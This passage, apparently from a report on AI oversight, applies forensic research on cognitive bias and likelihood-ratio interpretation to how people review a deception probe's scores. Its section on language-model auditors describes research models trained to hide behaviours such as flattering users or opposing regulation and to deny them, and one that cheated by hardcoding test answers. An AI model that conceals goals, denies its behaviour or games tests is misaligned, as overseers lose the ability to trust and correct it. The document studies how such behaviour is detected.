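Seeing a score first can also change how people perceive the evidence. In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, Stewart and Kukucka (2025) asked 149 members of the public to compare a photo of a criminal with three candidates, who were randomly assigned confidence scores of 98, 90 and 84. On a seven-point scale, participants rated these candidates' similarity to the criminal at 4.2, 3.6 and 3.2 on average. The scores didn't affect which candidate participants finally identified, so a shift in perception need not change the decision. But Stewart and Kukucka also cite a study in which researchers shuffled the results of a database search, and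 fingerprint examiners more often declared a match with whichever print was at the top.

Forensic scientists developed a procedure to limit such effects, beginning with *Sequential Unmasking*, a 2008 letter about DNA interpretation. In the later version, linear sequential unmasking, the examiner analyses the crime-scene evidence before seeing the suspect's sample, an order similar to the one the FBI adopted after the Mayfield case. *Cognitive and human factors in legal layperson decision making* explains that examiners can revise their first analysis afterwards, but only within limits, and must document every change.

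A probe score is relevant to the reviewer's decision, so the company can't simply withhold it. But *Biased and Biasing* points out that even relevant information can bias an examiner, which is why the order matters. According to *Evaluating the validity of testimony*, an expanded version of the procedure starts with the evidence itself and then introduces the least biasing, most objective and most relevant information first. *Decision-making at the crime scene* considers it unclear how investigators could follow this at a real crime scene. It is much easier with transcripts, because software controls what the reviewer sees. The company could apply it like this:

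1. Show the transcript with the system prompt and tool outputs, which the reviewer needs to understand it. Hide the score, any passages the probe highlighted and the account's history.

2. Mix some randomly chosen transcripts into the queue, such as one for every three that the probe selected. Otherwise the reviewer knows that every score is above 0.8 without seeing it.

3. Ask for a verdict, a confidence level and the passages that support it, and save these before revealing anything else.

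4. Reveal the account's history, then the likelihood ratio. Let the reviewer change the verdict, but keep the first version and ask for a reason.

5. If a second person checks the case, hide the score and the first reviewer's verdict until that person has recorded one too.

In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues tested a similar order with 19 veterinary radiologists, who looked for 33 possible findings in X-rays of dogs. Those who recorded a provisional diagnosis before seeing the AI's output agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong, and rarely changed their minds. They took no longer than the others, were less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI, and found the AI less useful.

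Judging before seeing the score therefore protects reviewers from a wrong score, but may also lead them to ignore a right one. The AI in this study outperformed the radiologists, yet those who saw its output from the start became only slightly more accurate. A better reason to record the first verdict is that the company can use it as a second detector. The company can fit a fused ratio for the blind verdict and the probe score on transcripts where it knows the truth, such as lies it produced on purpose, and software can then combine the two. This wouldn't work if reviewers had already seen the score, because the company couldn't tell what their own reading had contributed to their verdicts.

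### Language models as auditors

Researchers have also given internal evidence to language models that work as auditors. In *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports*, Yoo (2026) had a small model, Qwen 2.5 7B, write reports on 60 passages from AI laws and policies. For some reports, the auditor received evidence from inside another model that had processed the passage, such as labels for features of its activations. As a control, Yoo gave the auditor internal evidence from a different passage without disclosing the mismatch. The auditor wrote 600 reports across ten kinds of evidence, and reviewers scored 240 of them from 1 to 5.

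| Evidence given with the passage | Correctness | Support from the passage | Usefulness | Misuse of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes on the text | 4.68 | 4.52 | 4.68 | 1.00 |
| Internal evidence | 4.60 | 3.25 | 4.00 | 2.50 |
| Both | 4.70 | 4.50 | 4.92 | 2.13 |
| Internal evidence from the wrong passage | 3.63 | 2.67 | 2.63 | 5.00 |

The auditor cited about ten pieces of evidence per report when the internal evidence was correct, and nearly as many when it came from another passage. Of the 60 reports with the wrong evidence, 39 scored at least 4 for both correctness and misuse. In those 39, the auditor understood the passage but supported its conclusion with irrelevant evidence. Only three of them included a warning that the evidence was weak. So a correct conclusion doesn't show that the evidence cited for it is sound.

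Giving the auditor both kinds of evidence produced the most useful reports, but this doesn't show that the internal evidence was responsible, because the combined package also had more items (about 23, compared with about three in the notes alone). The misuse scores also partly reflect the design, since an auditor can't misuse internal evidence it wasn't given.

For the harder task in *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or opposing AI regulation, and to deny it. An investigating agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 then questioned each model and made ten guesses at its behaviour. With ordinary chat alone, one of the guesses was right in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which didn't use activations, had another model write many varied openings for the suspect model to continue, and raised this to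 58%.

Tools that used the models' internals raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, but lowered it by nearly four percentage points on models with stronger training against confession. One tool, which altered activations to make the audited model more honest, cut overall success to 22.3% because the model often admitted to faults it didn't have and the agent followed up on these false admissions.

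Sheshadri and colleagues found that useful evidence often failed to help the agent, either because it didn't use the tool enough or because it couldn't work out what the evidence meant. For example, one model cheated on programming problems by writing in the answers to the test cases. A tool that labels features of activations pointed to the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and coding. With another model, the same tool raised the number of runs in which the agent detected the model's opposition to AI regulation from 1 to 8 out of 16.

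These results may also depend on how the researchers trained the test models. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, examined other sets of models with planted behaviours and found that some training methods damaged the models' general abilities. One common tool for reading activations revealed the planted behaviour better on less damaged models. Sheshadri and colleagues checked whether training had made their models worse at following instructions. But if it damaged other abilities, AuditBench may understate how well such tools work on a normal model.

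Neither study tested human reviewers or a calibrated probe score, so they can't show how often a person would misuse such a score. Both also used auditors far weaker than the leading models of late 2026. The results are more relevant to companies that use language models as reviewers, but those companies should still test the models they use.

Yoo's control would also work on human reviewers. The company could prepare 200 practice transcripts with known answers, then show half the reviewers the real scores and the other half scores from different transcripts. If the second group cites the score as support just as often, a reviewer's mention of the score isn't evidence that they checked it against the text. Comparing the two groups' verdicts on the same transcripts would show how much the score alone changes their decisions.

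## How people interpret reported strength of evidence

A reviewer can misread even a well-calibrated likelihood ratio. Psychologists have studied this mostly with mock jurors, who read testimony from a fictional expert and report how much it changed their minds. The results are discouraging, but some of the apparent misunderstanding comes from how researchers measured it.

### The effective likelihood ratio

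To find out how strongly someone took a piece of evidence, researchers ask for the person's odds before and after seeing it, then divide:

effective likelihood ratio = posterior odds / prior odds

Suppose a reviewer thinks a transcript is twice as likely to be honest as deceptive, so the prior odds of deception are 1 to 2, or 0.5. After learning that the probe's score has a likelihood ratio of 30, the reviewer says deception is three times as likely as honesty. The effective likelihood ratio is 3 / 0.5 = 6. Bayes' rule would have given odds of 15 to 1, so the reviewer moved in the right direction but far too little.

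This only works if people can express their real opinion. Many experiments ask for a percentage, and someone who sticks to whole numbers from 1 to 99 can't show an effective ratio above 9,801, even if they understood a ratio of a million perfectly well. The base rate in the company's traffic is 0.05%, which is too low a starting point for a reviewer to state in whole percentages.

### How far people move

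Morrison and colleagues reviewed 17 papers that presented numerical likelihood ratios to participants. Nine of these allowed a comparison with Bayes' rule. With one possible exception, the average effective ratio was always closer to 1 than the ratio the expert gave, and usually much closer. A ratio of 1 million often changed people's odds by a median factor of less than ten.

The experts in these studies stated the strength of their evidence as a likelihood ratio, as a random-match probability ("one person in 1,000 would match") or in words such as "strong support". No format was reliably best. In one experiment, the same people judged evidence with a ratio of 100 in all three formats, and the median effective ratio was below 10 in each. A chart that converted prior probabilities into posterior ones didn't help either. With a ratio of 25, median effective ratios ranged from 4.5 to 9.0 without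 the chart and from 4.1 to 5.4 with it.

People usually gave more weight to larger ratios, but that weight may not rise steadily with the ratio. In one experiment, participants responded more to a ratio of 450 than to 4.5, but no more to 495,000 than to 450. In another, 5 and 55 had about the same effect, while 550, 5,500 and 550,000 had a larger effect that was about the same for all three. Morrison and colleagues suggest that responses may jump once, somewhere between 100 and 450, and stay flat on either side. Most other experiments compared one ratio below that range with one above it, so they would have found a difference whether responses jump or rise steadily.

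The reviewers hypothesized the jump after seeing the results, and nobody has yet tested it directly. If it exists, it matters for the company because nearly all its ratios are below 100. Reviewers might treat ratios of 9.8 and 75 alike, although in ordinary traffic the first means a 0.5% chance of deception and the second a 3.6% chance.

### Why a small shift may not be a misunderstanding

Morrison and colleagues have serious doubts about the methods behind these results, including some of their own, since several of them ran experiments that the review covers. They conclude that it isn't yet possible to tell from the research which format is best.

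In seven of the papers, the expert gave a ratio for whether a trace came from the defendant, but the researchers asked participants how likely the defendant was to be guilty. These are different hypotheses, because a participant could accept the ratio in full and still think the defendant had left the trace innocently. A company would make the same mistake if it reported a ratio for resemblance and then asked reviewers about intent.

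Some studies also took the prior odds from one group of people and the posterior odds from another, so the effective ratio didn't describe any individual's reasoning. Participants in the same condition often gave very different answers, which averages hide.

Participants may also have had good reasons to discount the number. Most of the papers presented the evidence as part of an elaborate story, and people may not have believed that a shoeprint could be evidence as strong as the expert claimed. Similarly, a reviewer who knows that the company's ratio of 30 is based on five honest transcripts might sensibly treat it as 15, but the usual measure would count this as a failure to understand the ratio.

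Finally, all but two of the papers presented likelihood ratios without explaining what they mean.

### When "weak" support counts against

In *The expression and interpretation of uncertain forensic science evidence*, Martire, Kemp and colleagues (2013) found an error that discounting can't easily explain. They had 494 students and online workers read a summary of a theft trial in which an expert's evidence pointed to the defendant. Some saw a likelihood ratio of 4.5, 450 or 495,000, and others saw the corresponding phrase, from "weak or limited" to "very strong" support.

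A ratio of 4.5 made people slightly more inclined to think the defendant guilty, as it should, but support for guilt described as "weak or limited" made them less inclined. Martire and colleagues call this the weak evidence effect. A second experiment, with 411 people, added evidence that pointed to innocence, but weak support for innocence did not make people more inclined to think the defendant guilty.

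A follow-up in 2014, which Morrison and colleagues summarise, counted how many people moved the wrong way in each format.

| How the expert presented weak evidence | Participants who moved the wrong way |
|---|---|
| A phrase alone | 64% |
| A mark on an unnumbered line | 38% |
| A phrase, with the whole scale of phrases and their ratios | 32% |
| A likelihood ratio | 13% |

Martire and colleagues think expectations explain the effect. Jurors may expect a prosecution expert to offer strong evidence, and take weak support as a sign that the case is poor. That inference could be reasonable, since a prosecutor with better evidence would have used it. But it doesn't explain why a ratio of 4.5 produced the effect less often than the phrase did.

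The 13% may be mostly noise, since some people in online studies don't read carefully. In a later experiment where none of the evidence was described as weak, 6% to 8% of participants also moved the wrong way.

Reviewers of probe scores could make the same mistake. A score between 0.4 and 0.6 has a likelihood ratio of 2.5, and a reviewer who reads that it is "weak evidence of deception" might become more confident that the transcript is honest than they would be with no score. Reviewers may be especially prone to this because they expect a monitoring system to show them alarming cases.

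### DNA and shoeprints

In *Lay understanding of forensic statistics*, Thompson and Newman (2015) tested whether the type of evidence matters as well as the format. They recruited 541 American adults online to judge an invented sexual assault case. The victim couldn't identify the defendant, who had an alibi. Participants first read that a test of either DNA from a tap or a shoeprint on the bathroom floor had been inconclusive. They gave a verdict and estimated the chance of guilt, then did both again after reading that the test had in fact pointed to the defendant.

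The expert stated the strength as a random-match probability (1 in 100 or 1 in a million), a likelihood ratio (100 or a million) or a phrase ("moderate" or "very strong" support). About half the participants gave their answers as odds. The table shows their average effective ratios after Thompson and Newman limited the most extreme answers.

| Evidence and format | Weaker version | Stronger version |
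|---|---|---|
| DNA, all formats together | 5.5 | 13.2 |
| Shoeprint, random-match probability | 1.7 | 11.1 |
| Shoeprint, likelihood ratio | 4.4 | 1.3 |
| Shoeprint, phrase | 2.0 | 1.4 |

Stronger DNA evidence had more effect in every format, but stronger shoeprint evidence had more effect only when the expert gave a random-match probability. The apparent drop from 4.4 to 1.3 for likelihood ratios could be due to chance, since each combination had only about 22 people. Still, even multiplying the ratio by 10,000 produced no detectable increase.

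The other participants chose from a list of 17 answers, ranging from "impossible" to "certain to be guilty" in roughly tenfold steps. They moved a median of two steps for DNA, a ratio of about 100, and one step for shoeprints, a ratio of about 10. Those who gave their own odds had a median effective ratio of only 1.5. Both groups received the same testimony, so much of the supposed undervaluing of evidence seems to depend on how researchers collect the answers. It isn't clear which answers are closer to what people believe. Morrison and colleagues suspect that people choose a position on such a list without paying much attention to the numbers beside it.

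Thompson and Newman also asked each participant how likely it was that an innocent man would be incriminated by coincidence (m), by a laboratory error (e) or by someone planting evidence (f). When all three are small, the evidence can't be worth more than about

likelihood ratio = 1 / (m + e + f)

This extends the formula that explains the Adam Scott case, in which contamination produced a false DNA match. Someone who accepts the expert's 1 in a million chance of a coincidental match, but puts the chances of error and planting at 1 in 1,000 each, should use a ratio of about 500. By this fairer standard, the people who chose from the list gave DNA about the right weight but still undervalued shoeprints by a factor of about 30. Those who answered in odds gave the evidence far too little weight overall. Their median effective ratio was 1.5, while their own estimates of error implied 98.

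Participants rated their understanding of the evidence at 6 out of 7 on average. Yet 64% of them accepted at least one statement equivalent to the prosecutor's fallacy, such as the claim that the defendant was 100 times more likely than a random person to be the source of the DNA. The rate was 86% among those shown a likelihood ratio, 78% among those shown a random-match probability and 26% among those shown a phrase.

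These figures probably exaggerate the problem. People were most likely to accept the false statement whose wording resembled what they had just read, so many may not have noticed the difference. In experiments that looked for the fallacy in the odds or probabilities participants gave, between 2% and 17% committed it.

Almost half the participants also agreed that the evidence had little value because many other people could have left the trace. Lawyers call this the defense attorney's fallacy. Reviewers can easily make the same error when the base rate is low. A score of 0.85 raises the chance of deception from 0.05% to 1.5%, but a reviewer who sees that about 67 of every 68 transcripts with that score are honest may decide that the score is worthless.

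### Explaining the ratio on video

An obvious remedy is to tell people what a likelihood ratio means. *Does explaining the meaning of likelihood ratios improve lay understanding?* (Thompson, Grady and Morrison, 2025) tested this by showing participants a video of a voice-comparison expert who reported a ratio of 30 or 3,000. In half the conditions, the expert also explained likelihood ratios and how to update odds with them.

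Some participants started with even odds and ended with odds equal to the expert's ratio. Their answers are ambiguous, because from even odds a correct update to a ratio of 30 gives posterior odds of 30 to 1, and so does the prosecutor's fallacy. Morrison and colleagues therefore leave these ambiguous answers out of both counts:

| | Saw the explanation (232 people) | Did not see it (272 people) |
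|---|---|---|
| Updated as Bayes' rule requires | 7 (3.0%) | 2 (0.7%) |
| Gave odds that fit the prosecutor's fallacy | 31 (13%) | 47 (17%) |

Thompson and colleagues found no convincing evidence that the explanation helped. Only nine people in the whole table updated correctly, so the difference in the first row could be due to chance.

Two flaws may have weakened the explanation. It used a ratio of 4 instead of the one in the testimony, and its first example started from even odds, which may have taught some people the fallacy. A company that trains its reviewers on balanced test sets would risk teaching them the same fallacy.

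The test was also very strict, because participants passed only if their effective ratio equalled the one presented. Someone who turned a ratio of 30 into 25 would have failed, though that difference should not change any decision about a transcript. Participants with a higher opinion of the expert and the methods also tended to have higher effective ratios, which suggests that some participants deliberately discounted the ratio they were given.

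### Likelihood ratios or error counts

In *Diagnostic information produces better calibrated judgments about forensic comparison evidence*, Ribeiro, McKimmie and Tangen (2022) tried replacing the likelihood ratio with a record of examiners' past performance. In their first experiment, 738 people read about a murder and a fingerprint on the victim's windowsill. Half were given a likelihood ratio, and the others read how examiners had done on 100 pairs of prints that matched and 100 that didn't, for example that they were right about 99 of each. Everyone then rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was that the print was the defendant's.

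Ratings rose with the strength of the evidence in both groups, but 3.7 times as steeply in the group that saw the counts. Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that forensic examiners should strongly consider reporting evidence this way.

However, the researchers acknowledge that the strengths in the two formats weren't numerically matched. The counts also imply likelihood ratios. For example, examiners who are right about 99 of 100 matching pairs and 99 of 100 non-matching pairs declare a match 99 times as often when the prints match as when they don't, which is a likelihood ratio of 99.

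| Level | Correct decisions | Likelihood ratio those counts imply | Likelihood ratio shown to the other group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 63% | 1.7 | 55 |
| 3 | 75% | 3 | 550 |
| 4 | 88% | 7.3 | 5,500 |
| 5 | 99% | 99 | 550,000 |

The weakest counts describe examiners who are guessing, while the weakest likelihood ratio is real evidence. With the counts, a perfect reader who starts from even odds should answer 50% at the weakest level and 99% at the strongest. With the likelihood ratios, the same reader should answer 83% at the weakest level and 98% at the second, leaving little room to rise further. This reader's trend across the five levels would be about 3.5 times as steep with the counts, almost exactly what the experiment found. The steeper trend is therefore poor evidence that people understand counts better.

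The average ratings are more favourable to counts. The perfect reader would average 75 with the counts and 96 with the likelihood ratios, while participants averaged 74 and 77. But people who saw the counts may simply have repeated the accuracy figure. In the second experiment, participants who learned only that examiners were right 63% of the time gave an average rating of 63. That is correct at even odds, but would be badly wrong at a base rate as low as the company's.

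The second experiment, with 499 people, combined the formats. Some participants saw a likelihood ratio of 5.5 million together with counts showing either 63% or 99% accuracy. Ratings averaged 65 with the lower accuracy and 89 with the higher, and adding the likelihood ratio made no significant difference. Participants were right to rely on the counts, whether or not they knew why. If examiners wrongly declare a match for 37 of every 100 pairs that don't match, the likelihood ratio for a declared match can't be in the millions. Showing reviewers a probe's error rate may similarly keep an implausibly large likelihood ratio from misleading them.

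### From mock jurors to trained reviewers

Mock jurors differ from a company's reviewers in several ways that could affect how well they understand reported strength of evidence. Thompson and Newman's participants had no training, earned 70 cents for judging a single case in 20 to 30 minutes, and never learned whether they were right. A reviewer may judge hundreds of transcripts in the same format.

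Professionals seem to understand this kind of evidence better. In a 1998 study that Morrison and colleagues describe, students and professionals read excerpts from real trials, including three that contained the prosecutor's fallacy. Students of forensic medicine accepted those three as correct 69% of the time, students of forensic science 32% and criminal-justice professionals 15%. In *Likelihood ratios in psychological expert opinion, and their reception by professional judges* (2022), Rassin, Arbiyah and colleagues gave Dutch judges a psychologist's opinion framed in likelihood ratios. The 79 judges in the second study showed satisfactory understanding, both in their own ratings and on a test. The test is better evidence than the self-ratings, given how highly Thompson and Newman's participants rated themselves.

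But recognising a false statement is easier than updating by the right amount, and even experts may not use a ratio at all. *Simplifying likelihood ratios* (2002) says that doctors seldom use likelihood ratios because they need a calculator to convert between probabilities and odds. The radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment gave an AI's predictions too little weight.

Training has some promise. *Juror comprehension of forensic expert testimony* (Eldridge, 2019) describes a two-hour course that improved lay people's Bayesian reasoning by teaching them to work with counts of cases. A company can easily give its reviewers such a course, though a court can't give one to jurors. Software can also do the arithmetic, which many people get wrong. When researchers gave people the frequency of a type of hair and asked how many residents of a city of 500,000 would share it, fewer than half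 answered correctly even in the easiest version of the question.

Feedback should help too, but only to a limited extent, because a reviewer has to read about 68 transcripts with a score of 0.85 to find a deceptive one, and the lies that the reviewer misses may never be discovered. Reviewers also learn from experience how often such alarms are right, which is the posterior probability. This is useful while conditions stay the same, but if the base rate rises tenfold, a reviewer who has learned that these alarms are nearly always false will be wrong and may take a long time to notice.

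The report's format may matter less to reviewers than these experiments suggest. According to *Current state*, a review of research on DNA evidence, Bali and Martire gave lay people an entire expert report instead of a short extract and found that the format of the conclusion had no significant effect on their assessments. A reviewer with a whole transcript to read is in a similar position.

The size of the shifts in these studies is therefore a poor guide to how reviewers will behave, but reviewers will probably make the same types of error. Even a small rate of the prosecutor's fallacy would matter. Suppose 85 of 100 reviewers treat a ratio of 30 as if it were 5, and 15 mistake it for the posterior odds. In ordinary traffic, the first group would put the chance of deception at 0.25% and the second at 97%, while the correct figure is 1.5%. The median effective ratio would be 5, so a manager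 who looked only at the median would think reviewers were too cautious. Using stronger language to correct this would not help the 15 reviewers who are already far too certain.

The company can find out by testing its own reviewers. Morrison and colleagues recommend collecting each person's odds before and after seeing the ratio, using prior odds well away from even, and including ratios that point in each direction. They would also ask what odds the person now holds and what the odds would be if the person applied Bayes' rule to the ratio as given. A reviewer who answers the second question correctly and gives a lower figure for the first understands the ratio but doesn't fully trust it. Good ratios for the company to test would be 2.5, 10, 30 and 75, along with a score that is eight times as probable for an honest transcript.

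This test should use short case descriptions with stated prior odds, not transcripts that the reviewer has just read, because a reviewer who has read the transcript may be right to change their odds very little on seeing the score. In the earlier example of a text classifier that responds to the phrase "I have double-checked this", the probe's ratio falls from 30 to about 1.7 for transcripts that the classifier has already flagged. A reviewer who was already suspicious because of that phrase, and then changed their odds by a factor of 1.7, would be reasoning correctly even though their effective ratio was far below 30.

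## Writing the report for a human reviewer

Forensic laboratories have standards for what an expert's report must contain, and most of the requirements also suit a report of a probe score. The standards are less strict about how to express the result, and statisticians still disagree about whether an expert should give a likelihood ratio.

### What the report should contain

In 2009, an association of forensic laboratories in the UK and Ireland published a standard for expert opinions. Its four principles, as listed in Counsel's *Good match*, are balance, logic, robustness and transparency. The European Network of Forensic Science Institutes (ENFSI) built on that standard in its *Guideline for Evaluative Reporting in Forensic Science* (2015). For balance, the expert must evaluate the findings under at least two competing hypotheses. If nobody can formulate an alternative, the expert has to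 say that the report doesn't assess the strength of the evidence. Logic means reporting the probability of the findings under each hypothesis, never the probability of a hypothesis given the findings. A robust opinion can withstand cross-examination, and a transparent one lets the reader see how the expert reached it.

The newest standard, ISO's *Forensic sciences* (2025), has a part on reporting. Standards bodies in 34 countries had to adopt the ISO text by December 2025. Every report must describe the items, the examinations and the results, and identify the person responsible. It should also state what the customer asked for, which methods the examiner used, and which items the laboratory accepted but didn't analyse.

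For a probe score, these requirements lead to the following list.

| What to report | Why the reviewer needs it |
|---|---|
| The two hypotheses | The company's ratio of 30 falls to about 2 if the alternative to deception is a story. |
| The unit | A ratio for a message doesn't apply to a conversation. |
| The likelihood ratio, with its counts and range | The 30 rests on only five honest transcripts. |
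| The calibration data, with the model and probe versions | The ratio may be wrong for other kinds of transcript. |
| Validation results | They show whether the ratio held on new transcripts. |
| Known failure conditions | The reviewer can check whether any of them apply. |
| What the probe didn't examine | A score can't reveal anything about material the probe never processed. |
| Who is responsible | The reviewer may have questions. |

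If the software cuts long transcripts short, or the probe scores only the model's replies, a reviewer may wrongly assume that a low score covers the whole transcript. ISO also asks laboratories to disclose when they analysed an item despite doubts about its suitability. A transcript in a language missing from the calibration set raises such doubts, but the probe will still score it, and the score will look like any other.

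Afroze points out in *Governing Algorithmic Evidence* that researchers may have validated a different version of a system from the one that produced the evidence. Without the version number, nobody can tell whether the published error rates apply.

The company should go further on validation than ISO requires. The ISO part on interpretation only recommends that relevant validation studies support a method. Morrison, Elliot and colleagues (2025), in *A guide to ISO 21043 forensic sciences*, favour methods that laboratories have calibrated and validated under casework conditions. Calibrating and validating under those conditions is easier for a probe team than for most laboratories.

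The report can still be short. ISO lets a laboratory put known limitations in an appendix, or provide them on request if the laboratory states in the report that they are available.

A tool's name can also influence the reader. *Communicating Forensic Findings* (Koch, 2025) summarises a workshop at which Judge J. Michael Ryan said that some American courts now avoid calling witnesses "experts" because jurors may give the testimony too much weight. For the same reason, "deception probe score" is a better dashboard label than "lie detector result".

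### Four ways to state the result

*The Prosecutor's Fallacy and Expert Testimony* (2025) finds no consensus on the best way to report forensic evidence, partly because it isn't clear how readers understand each format. Experiments with mock jurors haven't settled the question. The choice of format therefore depends mostly on what each one lets the reviewer do.

A numerical likelihood ratio is the only one of the four that a reader can put directly into Bayes' rule, but its wording can mislead. In an example from the University of Dundee's *Communicating uncertainty*, fibres provide "50 times more support" for one hypothesis than another. A reader could easily take this to mean that the hypothesis is 50 times more probable. "This score is 30 times more probable if the transcript is deceptive" is clearer because the probability explicitly refers to the score.

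A verbal scale replaces ranges of ratios with standard phrases. ENFSI offers the scale below as an illustration. The last two columns apply it to the company's probe and its base rate of 1 in 2,000.

| Likelihood ratio | Support for the first hypothesis over the second | Company's scores | Chance of deception in ordinary traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | None | 0.05% |
| 2 to 10 | Weak | 0.4 to 0.8 | 0.1% to 0.5% |
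| 10 to 100 | Moderate | 0.8 to 0.95 | 0.5% to 4.8% |
| 100 to 1,000 | Moderately strong | Above 0.95, with the cap of 150 | 4.8% to 33% |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | Strong | None | 33% to 83% |
| 10,000 to 1,000,000 | Very strong | None | 83% to 99.8% |
| Over 1,000,000 | Extremely strong | None | Over 99.8% |

These bands are conventions. Morrison and colleagues call the match between numbers and phrases arbitrary, and different scales use different phrases and ranges. In their own version of this table, any ratio between 0.5 and 2 means no support, whereas ENFSI's version has no phrase for a ratio of 1.5. SWGDAM, a working group on DNA analysis that advises the FBI, also describes verbal scales as conventions reached by consensus, but sees an advantage in every analyst using the same scale, because the same number then always gets the same words.

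Consistency is the best argument for a scale. A company that adopted this one couldn't call a ratio of 30 "strong" in one report and "moderate" in another. ENFSI tells experts to calculate the ratio before choosing the phrase, and to use one scale for all types of evidence, so the company should use the same terms for evidence from its probe and its text classifier.

But the phrases can mislead. Even at a ratio of 1,000, which counts as "strong support" for deception, the transcript is still twice as likely to be honest as deceptive. A difference of one transcript can also change the phrase. Scores between 0.6 and 0.8 have a ratio of 9.8, which is weak support, but with 22 honest transcripts in that band instead of 23, the ratio would be 10.2 and the support moderate. Above 0.95, the phrase depends on whether the company caps the ratio at 150 or at the 50 it can justify with 95% confidence.

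Readers may also take "weak support" as evidence for the other side, as some mock jurors did. ENFSI warns about this and requires experts to add a comment if the phrase could mislead. Naming both hypotheses helps, though the 2009 British and Irish scale includes only one. Morrison and colleagues argue that a phrase about support isn't a likelihood ratio, since it leaves out how probable the evidence is under each hypothesis. ENFSI also allows wording that compares these probabilities, such as "slightly more probable" for ratios from 2 to 10. With either wording, the report must indicate the ratio's order of magnitude.

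Counts of hits and false alarms show how much data the ratio is based on. A reader who sees "30 of 200 deceptive transcripts and 5 of 1,000 honest ones were flagged" can recalculate the ratio and notice that it depends on only five false alarms. But the reader may also compare 30 with 5 and forget how rare deceptive transcripts are. Using the same denominator for both groups, as in "150 per 1,000 deceptive transcripts and 5 per 1,000 honest ones", doesn't remove this risk. Counts for ordinary traffic are safer, such as 30 deceptive transcripts and 1,999 honest ones flagged out of 400,000.

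The reviewer mainly wants to know how likely deception is, and a table of posterior probabilities shows this directly. The table below is for a score between 0.8 and 0.9, and gives each posterior as a range calculated from the range for the ratio.

| Base rate | Ratio of 13 | Ratio of 30 | Ratio of 92 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.13% | 0.3% | 0.9% |
| 1 in 2,000 (ordinary traffic) | 0.6% | 1.5% | 4.4% |
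| 1 in 200 | 6% | 13% | 32% |
| 1 in 20 | 41% | 61% | 83% |
| 1 in 2 | 93% | 97% | 99% |

Every entry in the table depends on a base rate that the reader chooses, so the table is consistent with the rule that the expert shouldn't state the probability of a hypothesis. It also shows that the base rate often matters more than the uncertainty in the ratio.

Reviewers can misuse the table by choosing whichever row supports their suspicion, so the report should mark the company's estimate and ask reviewers to give a reason if they use a different one.

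The company should give the numerical ratio with its counts, followed by this table. It could add the verbal phrase if several teams share reports, but should never use it alone. This is a judgement based on what each format leaves out, because nobody has tested this combination on reviewers of probe scores.

### The dispute over giving a ratio

Steven Lund and Hari Iyer, statisticians at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, set out the main objection to reporting ratios in *Likelihood Ratio as Weight of Forensic Evidence*. Bayes' rule tells people how to revise their own beliefs, so all its terms should belong to the same person:

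reader's posterior odds = reader's prior odds × reader's likelihood ratio

Forensic practice replaces the reader's own likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule with the expert's. Lund and Iyer argue that Bayesian decision theory doesn't justify this, because the expert's ratio depends on choices the reader might not share.

One such choice is how much weight to give each scenario within a hypothesis. The company's ratio of 30 weights the three kinds of honest transcript by their shares of the calibration set. Suppose a reviewer knows the user often writes fiction, and thinks that if this transcript is honest, there is a 45% chance that it is a correct answer, 5% that it is a mistake and 50% that it is a story. The same counts then give

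LR = 15% / (0.45 × 0.11% + 0.05 × 1.7% + 0.50 × 7.5%) = 15% / 3.9% ≈ 3.9

The choice of statistical model matters too. Lund and Iyer want experts to state what would make a model reasonable, then report the range of ratios that such models can produce. Repeating this with different criteria shows how much the answer depends on the assumptions. They call the sets of assumptions a lattice, and the resulting ranges an uncertainty pyramid. A much simplified version for the company's score of 0.85 might look like this:

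| Assumptions | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|
| A straight line fits the log-odds, and honest transcripts are mixed as in the calibration set | 31 |
| The same mix, but either the line, the whole band or half of the band could be right | 16 to 85 |
| The whole band is right, but honest transcripts could be any mix of the three kinds | 2 to 135 |

Even these ranges leave out sampling error. For this score, they show that finding out whether the user asked for a story would help more than choosing a better curve.

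Lund and Iyer (2024), in *The Influence of Validation Data on Logical and Scientific Interpretations*, say that readers should treat an expert's statement as a piece of evidence instead of adopting the expert's ratio. Whether the statement is a verdict, a ratio or the output of an algorithm, the reader has to judge how probable it would be under each hypothesis. To do this, the reader needs to know how many validation tests the expert did, under what conditions and with what results, none of which can be learned from a description of the method as "validated".

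Suppose two teams report a ratio of 1,000 for their probes' highest scores. In both teams' tests, 30 of 200 deceptive transcripts got such a score and no honest ones did, but the first team tested 6,000 honest transcripts and the second only 100. A reader who starts out regarding every possible rate as equally likely would estimate each rate as

(cases with the score + 1) / (cases tested + 2)

For deceptive transcripts, this is 31/202, or about 15%. For honest ones, it is 1/6,002 for the first team and 1/102 for the second. The reader therefore gets ratios of about 920 and 16, although the teams reported the same number. A different starting assumption would change both ratios, but the second team's claim would still be much weaker.

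Afroze gives *State v. Loomis* (2016) as an example of what happens when readers don't get such data. The Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed a judge to use a score from COMPAS, software that predicts reoffending, when sentencing a defendant. It did so partly because the defendant had received the score and a general description of the software. Afroze objects that these don't replace the data and validation studies needed to challenge the score.

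Supporters of likelihood ratios reply that the practice Lund and Iyer attack doesn't exist. Gittelson, Berger and colleagues (2018), in *A response to “Likelihood ratio as weight of evidence”*, agree that nobody should impose a ratio on a decision-maker, and say that courts often examine the basis for an expert's figures. They consider the ratio the most informative summary of the evidence, and want experts to present it and explain how they constructed it and what they based it on. Lund and Iyer answer in their 2024 paper with an appendix of passages from the forensic literature that they think encourage readers to adopt the expert's ratio as their own.

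The two sides disagree more sharply about ranges. Some Bayesians call it nonsensical to put a range around a likelihood ratio, because the ratio already accounts for the expert's uncertainty. ENFSI takes a middle position and suggests that experts test how much the ratio changes with different probabilities. Lund and Iyer consider such limited checks inadequate. For a probe, a range seems useful, because a ratio of 30 from five honest transcripts deserves more caution than the same ratio from 500.

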